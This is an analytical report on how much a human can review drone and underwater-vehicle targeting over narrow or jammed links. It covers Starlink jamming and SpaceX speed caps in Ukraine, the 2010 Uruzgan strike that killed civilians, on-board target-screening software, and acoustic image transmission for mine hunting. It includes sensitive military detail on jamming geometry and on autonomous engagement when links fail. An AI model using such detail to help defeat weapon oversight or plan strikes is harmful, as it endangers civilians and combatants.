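At 10 Mbit/s, an image chip takes less than two thousandths of a second to send, so the link hardly limits a referral. A winged drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can circle a doubtful truck at a distance of 500 metres in a little under two minutes, a small part of a two-hour flight. An FPV pilot at long range cannot spare that time. The winged drone's pilot could look at the striped truck from every side and ask a commander about it, as long as Russian air defenses did not shoot the drone down first.

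### Jamming a satellite link from the ground

A jammer near the target has a large advantage over an ordinary radio link because it is much closer to the drone than the operator is. It loses that advantage against video sent over Starlink because the receiver is the satellite, and the drone and the jammer are both about 500 kilometres from it. The distances in the jamming-to-signal formula therefore cancel out, leaving only power and how narrowly each antenna focuses it. The drone's terminal sends its signal in a narrow beam aimed at the satellite, so a small jammer that spreads its power in all directions causes little interference.

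A drone guided over Starlink receives commands from satellites through an antenna that faces the sky, so it picks up much less from a jammer on the ground than an ordinary drone's antenna would. This protection is only partial because the satellite's signal is weak when it arrives, and a strong jammer directly below may still drown it out. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) reported that Starshield adds an encrypted signal that is harder to jam, and that Pentagon contracts covered 3,000 terminals in Ukraine.

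To counter Starlink-guided drones, Russia uses a large jamming complex called Volna Kupol Garant. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, explains in the Odessa Journal that it directs powerful interference from the ground at the satellites. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026) cites his figure of 20 square kilometres for the area it protects. *Ukraine's Drones Are Destroying Russian Jammers Designed To Stop Them* (Low, 2026), which reposts a report by Axe, cites his price of $1.5 million. If the protected area is a circle, it is about 5 kilometres across, so covering 100 kilometres of supply road would take 20 complexes and cost $30 million.

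Interference aimed at the satellite blocks what the drone sends, so the pilot loses the picture first. The commands probably fail soon afterwards, because the network must receive signals from a terminal to keep it connected. If the target is in the middle of the protected circle, the pilot's last picture comes from 2.5 kilometres away, 90 seconds before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. At that distance, even the sharper camera from the earlier examples would put only two or three pixels across a truck. A jammer can therefore prevent a person from identifying the drone's target even if it fails to stop the drone.

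Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites* cites Beskrestnov as writing that Russian forces first jammed Starlink near Kharkiv in 2024, while the Odessa Journal reports that the same expert dated it to 2023. In both accounts, Ukrainian forces found and destroyed the jammer, and Russia made no further large-scale attempts until 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its mid-range strikes. In Reuters' *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, four Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots said in July that Russian forces were installing powerful jammers and camouflaging cargoes. The jammers are easy to find because they have to transmit so strongly. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's Security Service and the 422nd drone regiment destroyed the first of these on 14 June 2026, and within a week Axe counted two hit by the regiment.

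These reports come from the Ukrainian side, which publishes its hits on jammers but not the number of drones it loses to them. Russia has kept deploying the jammers, which suggests its commanders think they work. *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast* (Vivdych, 2026) reports another strike on a jammer in November, a week after an adviser warned that Russia was fielding more. The American analyst Rob Lee, cited in The Public's *Russia has begun jamming Starlink*, said a rapid increase in jammer production could seriously complicate Ukraine's strikes. So far the jammers seem to protect particular places rather than whole supply routes.

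### When the provider cuts the link

A fault or decision at SpaceX can affect every Starlink-guided drone at once, while a jamming complex affects a few kilometres. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the whole Ukrainian front. SpaceX blamed its internal software.

SpaceX also controls where the terminals work. A Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Musk ordered service cut during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, and that some senior American officials shared his fear that Russia would escalate. Ukrainska Pravda describes SpaceX switching off the terminals partway through a drone operation for the same reason. Musk disputed similar accounts in 2023, saying service near Crimea had never been on.

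Fortune (2026) reported that Musk allowed Ukraine to use Starlink on its own territory, including Russian-occupied regions, but restricted its use inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked President Donald Trump in July 2026 to help lift that restriction. Sources told the Kyiv Independent that Musk still opposed its use for strikes deep inside Russia, although the *Financial Times* had reported that he was open to it if the White House agreed. For now, pilots can use Starlink to watch targets in occupied Donetsk but not inside Russia.

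Russia also used Starlink. In January 2026 Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had evidence of "hundreds" of attacks by Russian drones with Starlink terminals, according to Kottasová and Tarasova-Markina of CNN. SpaceX then temporarily limited terminals in Ukraine to 75 kilometres an hour, according to Osborne's *SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use*. The limit left terminals in trenches and command posts working but cut off most winged drones, which fly faster than that.

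A "white list" of authorised Ukrainian terminals followed in February. Fox Business' *Russian forces lose key battlefield advantage after Starlink terminals abruptly shut down* quotes Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying Russian terminals were already blocked. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective as a result. It expected Russia to need at least three years to find an adequate replacement.

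Ukraine's own strike drones also had to fly faster than the limit. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian forces use special military accounts that are exempt from it. On the night of 14 October 2026 the exemption stopped working properly. Drones lost their links at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit. At least three units reported regular losses at 75, the January limit, which suggests that some of the accounts had lost their exemption. Within about a day the threshold was 160 kilometres an hour for everyone. Beskrestnov said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukrainian forces had received no warning and that the change disrupted a number of missions.

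Accounts conflict over who ordered the change. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior American official said the president had never made such a request. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. Musk first said that the US government decides on any Starshield limits, but CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported that the decision was his. After full speed returned on 24 October, Musk wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate and called the disruption a contractual matter (ABC News,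 *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026).

The cap returned about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps* (2026) reported on 14 November that terminals over occupied territory had been limited to 161 kilometres an hour for five days. SpaceX denied making any change and blamed a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe this explanation. On 24 November Zelensky said limits were still in force, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense — Zelenskyy* (2026).

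The cap has harmed interceptor drones most, because they need high speed to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Cook reports that it has also halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said that the October changes had affected military operations only briefly. A strike drone that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour stays under the cap but could exceed it in a steep final dive, and the pilot would then lose the video just when the target was clearest.

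### Planning for a lost link

A drone battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told Militarnyi in October that it had expected to lose Starlink "sooner or later" and had systems that do not need the service. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026), Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that Kyiv was discussing either lifting the speed limit or buying a more expensive service package meant for aircraft. The package might get round the limit, but SpaceX would still be the provider.

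Axe (2026), in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves*, reports that the best mid-range drones of Ukraine's special forces carry backup navigation for when weather, terrain or jamming breaks the link. They use terrain matching, in which a downward-looking camera photographs the ground and software locates the drone by comparing the picture with stored images. Ukraine's defence ministry describes the same method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, where it says its drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite pictures loaded before the flight.

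Without such a check, a drone that has also lost satellite navigation has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. An unnoticed crosswind of 5 metres a second would push it about 900 metres off course in the three minutes it needs to cross a jammed area 5 kilometres wide. Matching the ground below to the stored pictures corrects that error. The method works best over distinctive ground and worst over open water, fresh snow or large uniform fields.

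Terrain matching guides the drone to the right place but does not select a target there. According to the ministry, an operator flies the drone at first, and on-board systems take over navigation and targeting once it reaches a chosen area. The software then recognises military equipment and marks a target for terminal guidance to follow. In this sequence, a person is clearly needed only until the drone reaches the area.

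Axe describes a different arrangement for the Hornet, a mid-range drone made by Swift Beat, whose operator approves targets that the software picks out. Axe argues that this makes jamming nearly pointless, because a drone that can lock on by itself has no live connection to break. That holds for steering, but to approve a target, the operator still has to receive a picture of it and get an answer back to the drone. Both messages are tiny compared with live video, so a weak link could carry them, but a link that has failed completely could not.

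A drone that needed approval to attack could cope with a jamming complex better than with a Starlink outage. It would cross the jammed area in about three minutes and could then refer other targets to its operator, although the operator could not closely review a truck parked in the middle of that area. An outage like the one in July 2025 lasts longer than a two-hour flight. A drone caught in it would run out of power before service returned, so its crew would have to choose beforehand between letting the software attack without approval and losing the drone.

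## American drones: from full video by satellite to on-board screening

The US Air Force flew the Predator and the larger Reaper by satellite long before Starlink existed. These drones can handle a lost link more cautiously than a one-way attack drone because they carry fuel for many hours and are meant to return. If the link fails, the aircraft fires nothing and follows a preloaded route, usually back toward its base. The crew loses its view of the target and may lose the target itself, but nobody has to choose between an unapproved attack and a lost aircraft.

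### Full video from the other side of the world

*SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016) describes how one Air Force crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing, while another in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The runway crew uses a direct radio link. An Air Force document on Predator operations, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists that link at 4.5 Mbit/s within about 185 kilometres, enough for colour or infrared video at 30 frames a second.

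Satellite rates are similar. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives a rate of 1 to 3 Mbit/s for video from an older camera on these drones. The satellite company Intelsat (2023), testing its own service, reports high-definition video at 3.9 Mbit/s through a very small aircraft antenna.

The video reaches the crew through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, and then through cables. The satellite adds the usual quarter of a second, and 12,000 kilometres of cable would add about 0.06 seconds. CorpWatch reports that a signal takes about one second to travel between the United States and a drone over Yemen. Distance accounts for only about a third of that, so compression, encryption and relay equipment probably account for the rest. If pictures and commands each take a second, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres between an event and the drone's response to it. Crews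 have to allow for this when they fire. General Atomics, which makes the drones, reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that low-orbit satellites significantly reduced the delay in early tests.

Capacity was a bigger problem than delay. Baghal found that the Air Force sent Predator and Reaper video entirely over commercial satellites because military ones had too little capacity. A 2010 plan would have raised the number of round-the-clock patrols from 45 to 65. Each patrol needs two aircraft while one relieves the other, so planners had to reserve satellite capacity for 98 aircraft at 3.9 Mbit/s each, or 382 Mbit/s in total. The Pentagon had to lease this capacity from companies that did not guarantee it, and commercial satellites had no protection against jamming. Enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan also used a $26 program to intercept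 Predator video, which the Air Force had left unencrypted because encryption slowed the link.

The Air Force also lacked people to watch the video. Baghal reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan collected 24 years of footage in 2009. Watching it once would take about 105 people a full working year.

### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. A Predator followed three vehicles that the team suspected of bringing Taliban reinforcements. At 8:46 a.m. two American helicopters destroyed all three. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, of whom up to 23 died and 12 were injured.

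Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. The Pentagon released the file in 2011, and it is available in the ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The file runs to about 2,000 pages and includes a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) calls these documents the only public record of an armed drone crew during a live operation.

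The Predator tracked the vehicles for about three and a half hours, sending video that would total 38 billion bits at 3 Mbit/s. The crew watched from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while a civilian contractor and six enlisted analysts, known as screeners, watched the same feed at Hurlburt Field in Florida. It also ran on a large screen at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar. The ground commander at Khod, who had to decide whether to strike, could not see the vehicles and relied on what the Predator's pilot told his air controller by radio.

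The video was unclear. The drone filmed in infrared until sunrise, from roughly 14,000 feet (4,300 metres). If its view was 50 metres wide and 640 pixels across, an adult half a metre wide filled about 6 pixels, fewer than the 8 needed for recognition, and a child filled fewer still. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the lead screener told McHale nobody could tell from the video what the men were carrying. The screener's team therefore reported "possible weapons". Holder notes that the crew identified three rifles and that the screeners agreed. The vehicles held no weapons, so the screeners, watching the same poor video, had confirmed the crew's mistake.

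The screeners typed their judgments into a text chat, and the crew in Nevada decided what to relay. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the exchanges from the investigation file.

| Time | What the screeners typed | What people in Afghanistan heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two children, near an SUV | "Two possible children" |
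| 7:10 | The vehicles are leaving the area and are too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing of this |
| After 7:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The crew had objected to the word "children" from the start, and the pilot complained that the screeners had not written "possible". When the air controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, the camera operator said they were about 12 without consulting the screeners. The screeners then agreed and revised their count to one adolescent. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The lead screener later told McHale that the "adolescents" had looked between 7 and 13 years old.

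At the last handover, the helicopter crews heard of three weapons and 21 military-age men but nothing about adolescents or children, according to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25 minutes.

McHale blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate reporting and the command posts in Afghanistan for poor analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was anything but an attacking force. Holder suggests this happened because the crew was looking for what the rules of engagement required for a strike, namely weapons, men of fighting age and hostile movement, and did not test whether the passengers might be ordinary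 travellers. Holder concedes that a single case cannot prove this is common.

The pilot's other explanation was that assuming an attack was the safe choice for the soldiers at Khod. That is a reasonable concern for people responsible for troops on the ground, but the pilot also withheld the evidence the ground commander needed to weigh it. The commander had time to hear that evidence, since the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Khod at the time of the strike.

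More bandwidth from the drone would have helped only if it brought a sharper picture. Any working radio link to Khod could have carried a line of text saying that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, but the screeners had no direct contact with anyone there.

### Software that chooses what to send

American programs since then have mostly tried to send less video by satellite. A drone that sent 100 image chips an hour would need an average of about 450 bits a second, nearly 9,000 times less than high-definition video. But software on the aircraft has to choose the chips, and there is little public information about how well it does so.

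SRC, a non-profit company in New York state, built the Agile Condor processing pod for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The pod hangs from a Reaper and runs recognition software on the camera's output. Unmanned Systems Technology (2019) reported a ten-month plan to fit it to the aircraft and find the best methods for identifying and tracking selected targets, using the satellite link only when needed. FlightGlobal reported the pod's first flight on a Reaper, in North Dakota in 2020, and said the system would find and track targets by itself and propose them to human commanders.

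The pod would also let a Reaper that lost its link keep watching its targets until the ground station came back, instead of returning to base, an official told Aviation Today (2020). The aircraft could then report what it had seen, but no one could act on that information while the link was down. Aviation Today also noted a lack of unclassified demonstrations. The published accounts show that the pod flew, but not what share of targets it found or how often it proposed the wrong ones.

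The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center ran **Smart Sensor**, a project with similar aims. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020) announced $93.3 million for software that recognises objects, points the drone's sensors and directs its flight. A spokesman for the center told Defense Daily that the aircraft would send processed data instead of raw data, for example by transmitting video only if it found something. Inside Defense reported that the project was meant to relieve overloaded data transmissions. The project also shared work with Agile Condor, and Janes reported that the pod's 2020 test flight showed the two teams' partnership.

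General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) announced another $94.8 million for a prototype that could conduct surveillance in contested environments, with work due to end on 31 March 2026. The announcements give costs and goals, but no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with human analysts has become public for either contract, so outsiders cannot judge what a Smart Sensor drone would fail to send.

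**CODE.** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed CODE assuming that a group of drones would have very little communication. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes software for existing aircraft that tolerates narrow or broken links. The drones share sensor data, divide the tasks and choose routes while one mission commander supervises the group. In earlier flights in California, two real and four simulated aircraft found and engaged ground targets with minimal supervision, according to GovCon Wire.

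The best-documented trials, those of DARPA's CODE program, took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a group of drones adapted to unexpected threats and new targets. Military Embedded Systems adds that a commander supervised the drones at first, and that when communications failed they kept to the intent of the plan without live human direction. In February 2019 the CODE team ran a final demonstration with six real drones and up to 14 simulated ones, which staff followed on a map from a small operations center, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA tests CODE program for collaborative autonomous systems*. The drones completed their objectives with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Ball (2019), in *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies*,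 reported that the Navy's aviation command would take over the software.

Those results show that aircraft can coordinate with little or no contact with a person. They are weaker evidence about targeting, because DARPA's public accounts do not give the number of decoys or civilian vehicles, if any, on the range. It is also unclear whether the commander approved each engagement before communications failed, or what the aircraft could do about a new target afterwards.

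### Objects the reviewer never sees

Suppose the software on a drone examines 1,000 objects along a road, and 20 of them are deceptive, such as military trucks made up to look like farm trucks. The software flags 12 of the 20 as suspicious and sends image chips of them to a reviewer. It labels the other 8 as farm trucks with high confidence and sends nothing. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will miss those 8, or 40 percent of the deceptive objects. A faster link would not change this, because the software never selects those 8 to send.

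The share of deceptive objects that the system catches is the share the software flags multiplied by the share of those the reviewer recognises. With software that flags 60 percent, a reviewer who recognises 90 percent of the flagged objects would catch 54 percent of the total. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't catch more than 60 percent.

The drone could avoid the problem by sending everything. If the software also flags 5 percent of the 980 ordinary objects, that adds 49 false alarms, for a total of 61 chips. The table is based on an assumed 50 kbit/s link and a reviewer who takes eight seconds per chip.

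| What the drone sends | Chips | Sending time | Review time | Deceptive objects the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged objects only | 61 | 20 s | 8 min | 12 |
| Flagged objects and 100 random others | 161 | 53 s | 21 min | about 13 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 5.5 min | 2 h 13 min | 20 |

Even this narrow link can carry far more than the reviewer has time to check. Sending everything might be worthwhile for a slow survey with several reviewers, but not for a drone that has minutes to act.

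The random sample finds only about one more deceptive object on average, but it gives people a chance to discover that the software is making confident mistakes. In this example, the 100 extra chips have about a 60 percent chance of containing at least one of the 8 deceptive objects. If one turns up, the crew could stop trusting the software on that road, and developers could retrain it. Without a sample, the crew couldn't tell the software's mistakes from an empty road. The drone could also store what it doesn't send for analysts to check after landing, but that would be too late for the mission.

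The software can also mistake a plywood tank for a real one. If it proposes every target to a commander, as Agile Condor's is meant to, a person still sees the decoy. But a weapon that refers only doubtful cases and attacks when its software is confident will attack a good decoy without human review. The rule for what the drone refers therefore affects the outcome as much as the quality of the software.

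Screening can also filter out the evidence against an attack. If similar software had searched the video of the vehicles in Uruzgan for armed men, it might have sent three chips of "possible weapons" and none of the child at the SUV, since a child is not a target. The designers would have to program the software to detect signs of civilians too, and to send them with the same priority.

Some of that evidence came from the vehicles' route. The screeners followed the vehicles on a digital map and decided that they were not flanking the troops. A chip would show only a truck, but sending the route as well would have taken little bandwidth. One 200-byte position report a minute for three and a half hours adds up to 336 kbit, less than a single full video frame.

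### Experiments with people on narrow links

Researchers have found that people can often control groups of robots without complete information about them. Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to guide a simulated swarm of robots through a foraging task at three levels of bandwidth. The volunteers did poorly at the lowest level but well at the other two. At the middle level, they saw only the swarm's centre and how far it had spread, instead of each robot's position.

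An online game gave a similar result with far more players. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people used a swarm of simple simulated robots to push an object through a maze, and one experiment gave them four levels of visual feedback. Players who saw only the swarm's average position finished faster than players who saw every robot.

These tasks involved steering, for which an average is often enough, but an average is useless to someone judging whether a particular figure beside a truck is a child. The swarm experiments therefore support sending summaries of where the drones are and what they are doing, leaving more capacity for detailed pictures of the few objects a person has to judge.

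Software can also fill gaps in what the operator receives. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests a display that predicts the swarm's state from its known behaviour when delay or limited bandwidth holds up the real data. That may work for a drone flying a planned route. For a truck with a human driver, it could mislead the operator, who might take the software's guess for an observation.

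Narrow links also affect how several reviewers work together. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) studied groups of operators who supervised robots remotely while some data was missing, as happens with lost packets or limited bandwidth. It treats communication between the operators as a separate design problem, alongside the data from the robots. The Uruzgan case supports this approach, because the crew and the screeners had the same video but very different ideas of what it showed.

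A newer approach accepts long gaps in contact but limits how long they last. In *iHERO* (2024), six simulated robots explored a 50 by 30 metre office while an operator monitored them. Some robots returned to deliver their maps, and the software planned the robots' movements so that updates reached the operator within a set limit of 120 or 240 seconds. The trial tested the planning method, not the quality of the operator's decisions. A two-minute delay is acceptable for a map of an office because the walls don't move, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would be 1.7 kilometres away by the time the operator saw it.

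## Sea-mine hunting over underwater acoustic links

A sea mine usually stays where the enemy laid it, so a navy can wait minutes or hours for a person to decide what an object on the seabed is. Mine hunting is also the closest current practice to a referral in the strict sense. An underwater vehicle searches the seabed with side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from the echoes on either side of its track. Its software marks mine-like objects, which navies call contacts, and a person judges whether each one deserves a closer look.

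A second review normally follows before anyone destroys the object. Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), a company release, describes a demonstration in which an underwater vehicle searched by itself and operators classified its contacts with the help of recognition software. A remotely operated vehicle then found the objects again and filmed them so that a person could identify them by eye. The release gives no times or error rates.

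### What sound can carry

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle without a cable has to send its data by sound. Murphy's doctoral thesis, *Progressively Communicating Rich Telemetry from Autonomous Underwater Vehicles via Relays* (MIT and Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2012), gives a rate of 10 to 500 bit/s for an acoustic modem with a range of up to 6 kilometres. A ship directly above the vehicle can receive 1 to 15 kbit/s through a narrow vertical beam, but in a minefield that position endangers the ship. Light carries 5 Mbit/s under water, but only for about 100 metres.

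Sound takes four seconds to travel 6 kilometres underwater, so a modem that waits for confirmation of every packet over that distance spends most of its time idle. Echoes from the surface and seabed arrive late and blur the signal, and layers of water with different sound speeds can bend it away from the receiver.

Both of the main trials below used the Woods Hole modem, which has modes from 80 to 5,388 bit/s. The slower modes lose fewer packets. Actual throughput can fall far below the nominal rate, as it did in a February 2010 trial described in *CAPTURE* (Murphy, Walls and colleagues, 2014). A survey vehicle 100 to 350 metres down, near the Pacific island of Rota, sent colour photographs to a ship that stayed within 600 metres of it. Fifteen pictures arrived in 3.75 hours, or one every 15 minutes, at about 35 bit/s. The modem was switching between modes of 520 and 5,400 bit/s to collect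 statistics, and lost packets and gaps in the schedule used up most of that capacity.

| Message | Size | At 35 bit/s (achieved) | At 80 bit/s | At 498 bit/s | At 5,388 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact report | 32 bytes | 7 s | 3 s | 0.5 s | under 0.1 s |
| Compressed sonar chip | 512 bytes | 2 min | 51 s | 8 s | 0.8 s |
| Photo preview | 2,047 bytes | 8 min | 3.4 min | 33 s | 3 s |
| Half an hour of raw sonar | 80 MB | 212 days | 93 days | 15 days | 33 hours |

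### Waiting for the vehicle to come back

The bottom row shows why navies have usually stored everything on board and reviewed it after recovery. The reviewer then sees the whole record in full detail, including objects that the on-board software did not flag.

Reviewing data only after recovering the vehicle is slow. Murphy estimates that launch and recovery may take an hour each, with hours more for the ascent from deep water. Until the crew has downloaded the data, the vehicle cannot resume its search, and nobody can send another vehicle to inspect what it found. The crew also learns of faults too late to fix them during the dive. A survey of a sunken torpedo bomber off California needed three dives because the strobe light failed on the first and a cable had come loose on the second.

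If a vehicle never returns, the navy loses the evidence it was carrying. In September 2026 Iran claimed to have seized an American REMUS 600 in the Strait of Hormuz (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*). Recovering a vehicle also brings a boat, often crewed, close to the area the navy is trying to keep people out of.

### Contact reports

At the other extreme, the vehicle can send only a position, a time and the software's score. This takes seconds even on a bad link and lets a commander send another vehicle to the spot while the search continues. But the reviewer sees only a point on a chart and has nothing to check the software's score against.

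Short messages can be more useful when they carry sensor measurements. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the underwater vehicle Sentry sent its ship individual readings from a chemical sensor. Murphy describes how scientists used them to choose new sites and change the survey while Sentry was still under water. Software computes a mine score from an image that stays on board, so a reviewer can do much less with the score.

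### Sending the picture by sound

Danckaers and Seto (2019), in *Transmission of images by unmanned underwater vehicles*, aimed to send the operator images of suspected mines during the search. Their software cropped each image to 80 by 140 pixels. Uncompressed, an image of that size is about 90 kbit and takes about three minutes to send at 498 bit/s.

The vehicle compresses each sonar image chip with vector quantization. Both the vehicle and the receiver hold the same library of 15,992 tiles, each 10 by 10 pixels, cut from 500 earlier sonar images. The vehicle divides a new chip into 112 tiles, finds the nearest match for each, and sends only the match's number, which takes 14 bits per tile instead of 800. The receiver looks up the numbers and rebuilds the image.

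Finding the matches took the vehicle's small computer about 35 seconds, several times longer than sending the result at 498 bit/s. A chip could still reach a person within a minute of its selection. In a sea test off Canada, every full-size chip arrived when the modems were less than 130 metres apart, and most packets were lost beyond that. The sound speed measured in the water that day implied a limit of 130 or 140 metres. The boat receiving the chips therefore has to follow very close to the vehicle.

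The team repeated the exercise in Scotland during Unmanned Warrior, a Royal Navy event in 2016. A surface boat received the chips, operators on board judged them, and a radio link passed them to a command center on shore. The software processed sonar files recorded earlier in the event, so the trial tested the whole chain without a vehicle searching in real time.

*CAPTURE* uses wavelet compression, which puts the coarse shapes of an image first and the detail afterwards. The operator gets a rough preview, which further data sharpens. In Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, in August 2011, the vehicles sent six previews of 2,047 bytes each. The operator asked for more of the fourth, and the vehicle sent data until that image reached 5,529 bytes. At the 35 bit/s of the Rota dive, that refinement would have taken another 13 minutes, so it matters that the operator can request it for one doubtful object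 and skip the rest.

The water in Buzzards Bay was too murky for photography, so the team used stored pictures. The team had also tried the system on a mine-hunting vehicle that May, but the mission was so short that only one sonar image got through.

### Whether people can still recognise a mine

Danckaers and Seto showed received chips to four experienced operators, who correctly judged whether the object was mine-like in an average of 18 out of 20 images. Danckaers and Seto conclude in their abstract that trained operators recognise targets in the received images as well as in the originals, but the evidence for that is thin. They report no score for the same operators on the original images, and they do not say whether the errors were missed mines or false alarms. With only 20 images, an operator who scores 18 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. They describe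 the test as a check on whether the method was worth pursuing, not a user survey. Murphy and colleagues report no recognition test.

The mosaic method has a drawback for review because every patch the operator sees comes from an older image. If the library has nothing like the new object, the receiver shows the closest patches it has. Danckaers and Seto had a mild version of this problem when their library had too few bright tiles, and they added more.

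Newer methods rebuild even more of the picture at the receiving end. *AquaScope* (2025) sends a short code from which a generative model, trained on underwater images, produces the picture. The model is also trained to handle damaged pieces of code. *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (2025) compresses sonar video while correcting its flaws, and it treats acoustic shadows as flaws. Mine hunters judge an object's shape partly from its shadow, so the correction could remove a clue that the reviewer needs. A model could also fill a gap with plausible seabed. Danckaers and Seto's receiver drew a black square wherever a tile number arrived corrupted, so the operator could at least see that something was missing.

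Sand ripples hide objects from detection software of the kind Danckaers and Seto used. The one rippled scene they analysed in detail also scored lowest on one of their two measures of image quality. A vehicle searching a rippled seabed may therefore flag too few objects and send poor images of those it does flag.

One remedy is to decide by location which images a person should see. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) tested this on sonar images from mine exercises off Belgium. The researchers mapped how hard it was to recognize targets on each part of the seabed and used the map to divide the images between expert operators and software. They found that including the operators was worthwhile. *On human perception and automatic target recognition strategies* also reports potentially significant gains from dividing the work, based on data from a real mine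 search. A vehicle at sea could rely on software over smooth sand and save images of rippled areas for full review after recovery.

### Surfacing, relay boats and cables

A vehicle can also surface and use radio. At 2 Mbit/s, it could send half an hour of raw sonar data in a little over five minutes, and the reviewer would see all of it at full quality. But the vehicle has to stop searching, and on the surface it is visible and exposed to jamming or capture. A relay boat or buoy lets the vehicle stay submerged, but the data still have to travel through the water by sound, so the reviewer gets image chips instead of the full record.

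Operators usually make the final inspection over a cable before destroying a mine. Murphy lists 1 Gbit/s over 12 kilometres for a physical tether, more than enough for live video. VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored article, describes an uncrewed boat that launches and recovers a tethered robot while the operators stay over the horizon. The operator can inspect the object from close up, as a fiber-optic drone's pilot can. However, this requires a separate trip to find the object again, and the boat has to wait above a suspected mine.

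The cable ends at the boat, so jamming can still cut the link from the boat to the operator. If that happens, the robot can back off and try again later. Murphy notes that a vehicle on a thin disposable fiber has to switch to an acoustic link if the fiber breaks.

### The Barracuda

The US Navy's newest mine destroyer, Raytheon's Barracuda, was designed to keep a person in the decision. Seapower's *Raytheon's Barracuda Sea Mine Assassin Progresses in Development* describes a device 48 inches (1.2 metres) long that weighs 26 pounds (12 kilograms). After launch, it releases a communications buoy and stays tethered to it. Four small water jets drive it to a suspected mine that a towed sonar has already found. An operator then uses sonar and a camera in its nose to confirm the mine ("for now," according to the article) before the device moves in and detonates. It carries a single charge and cannot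 be reused.

The U.S. Navy intends to launch it from an uncrewed boat that operators control over line-of-sight radio from a ship or the shore. With the ship's antenna at 20 metres above the water and the boat's at 3 metres, the curve of the Earth limits this link to about 25 kilometres.

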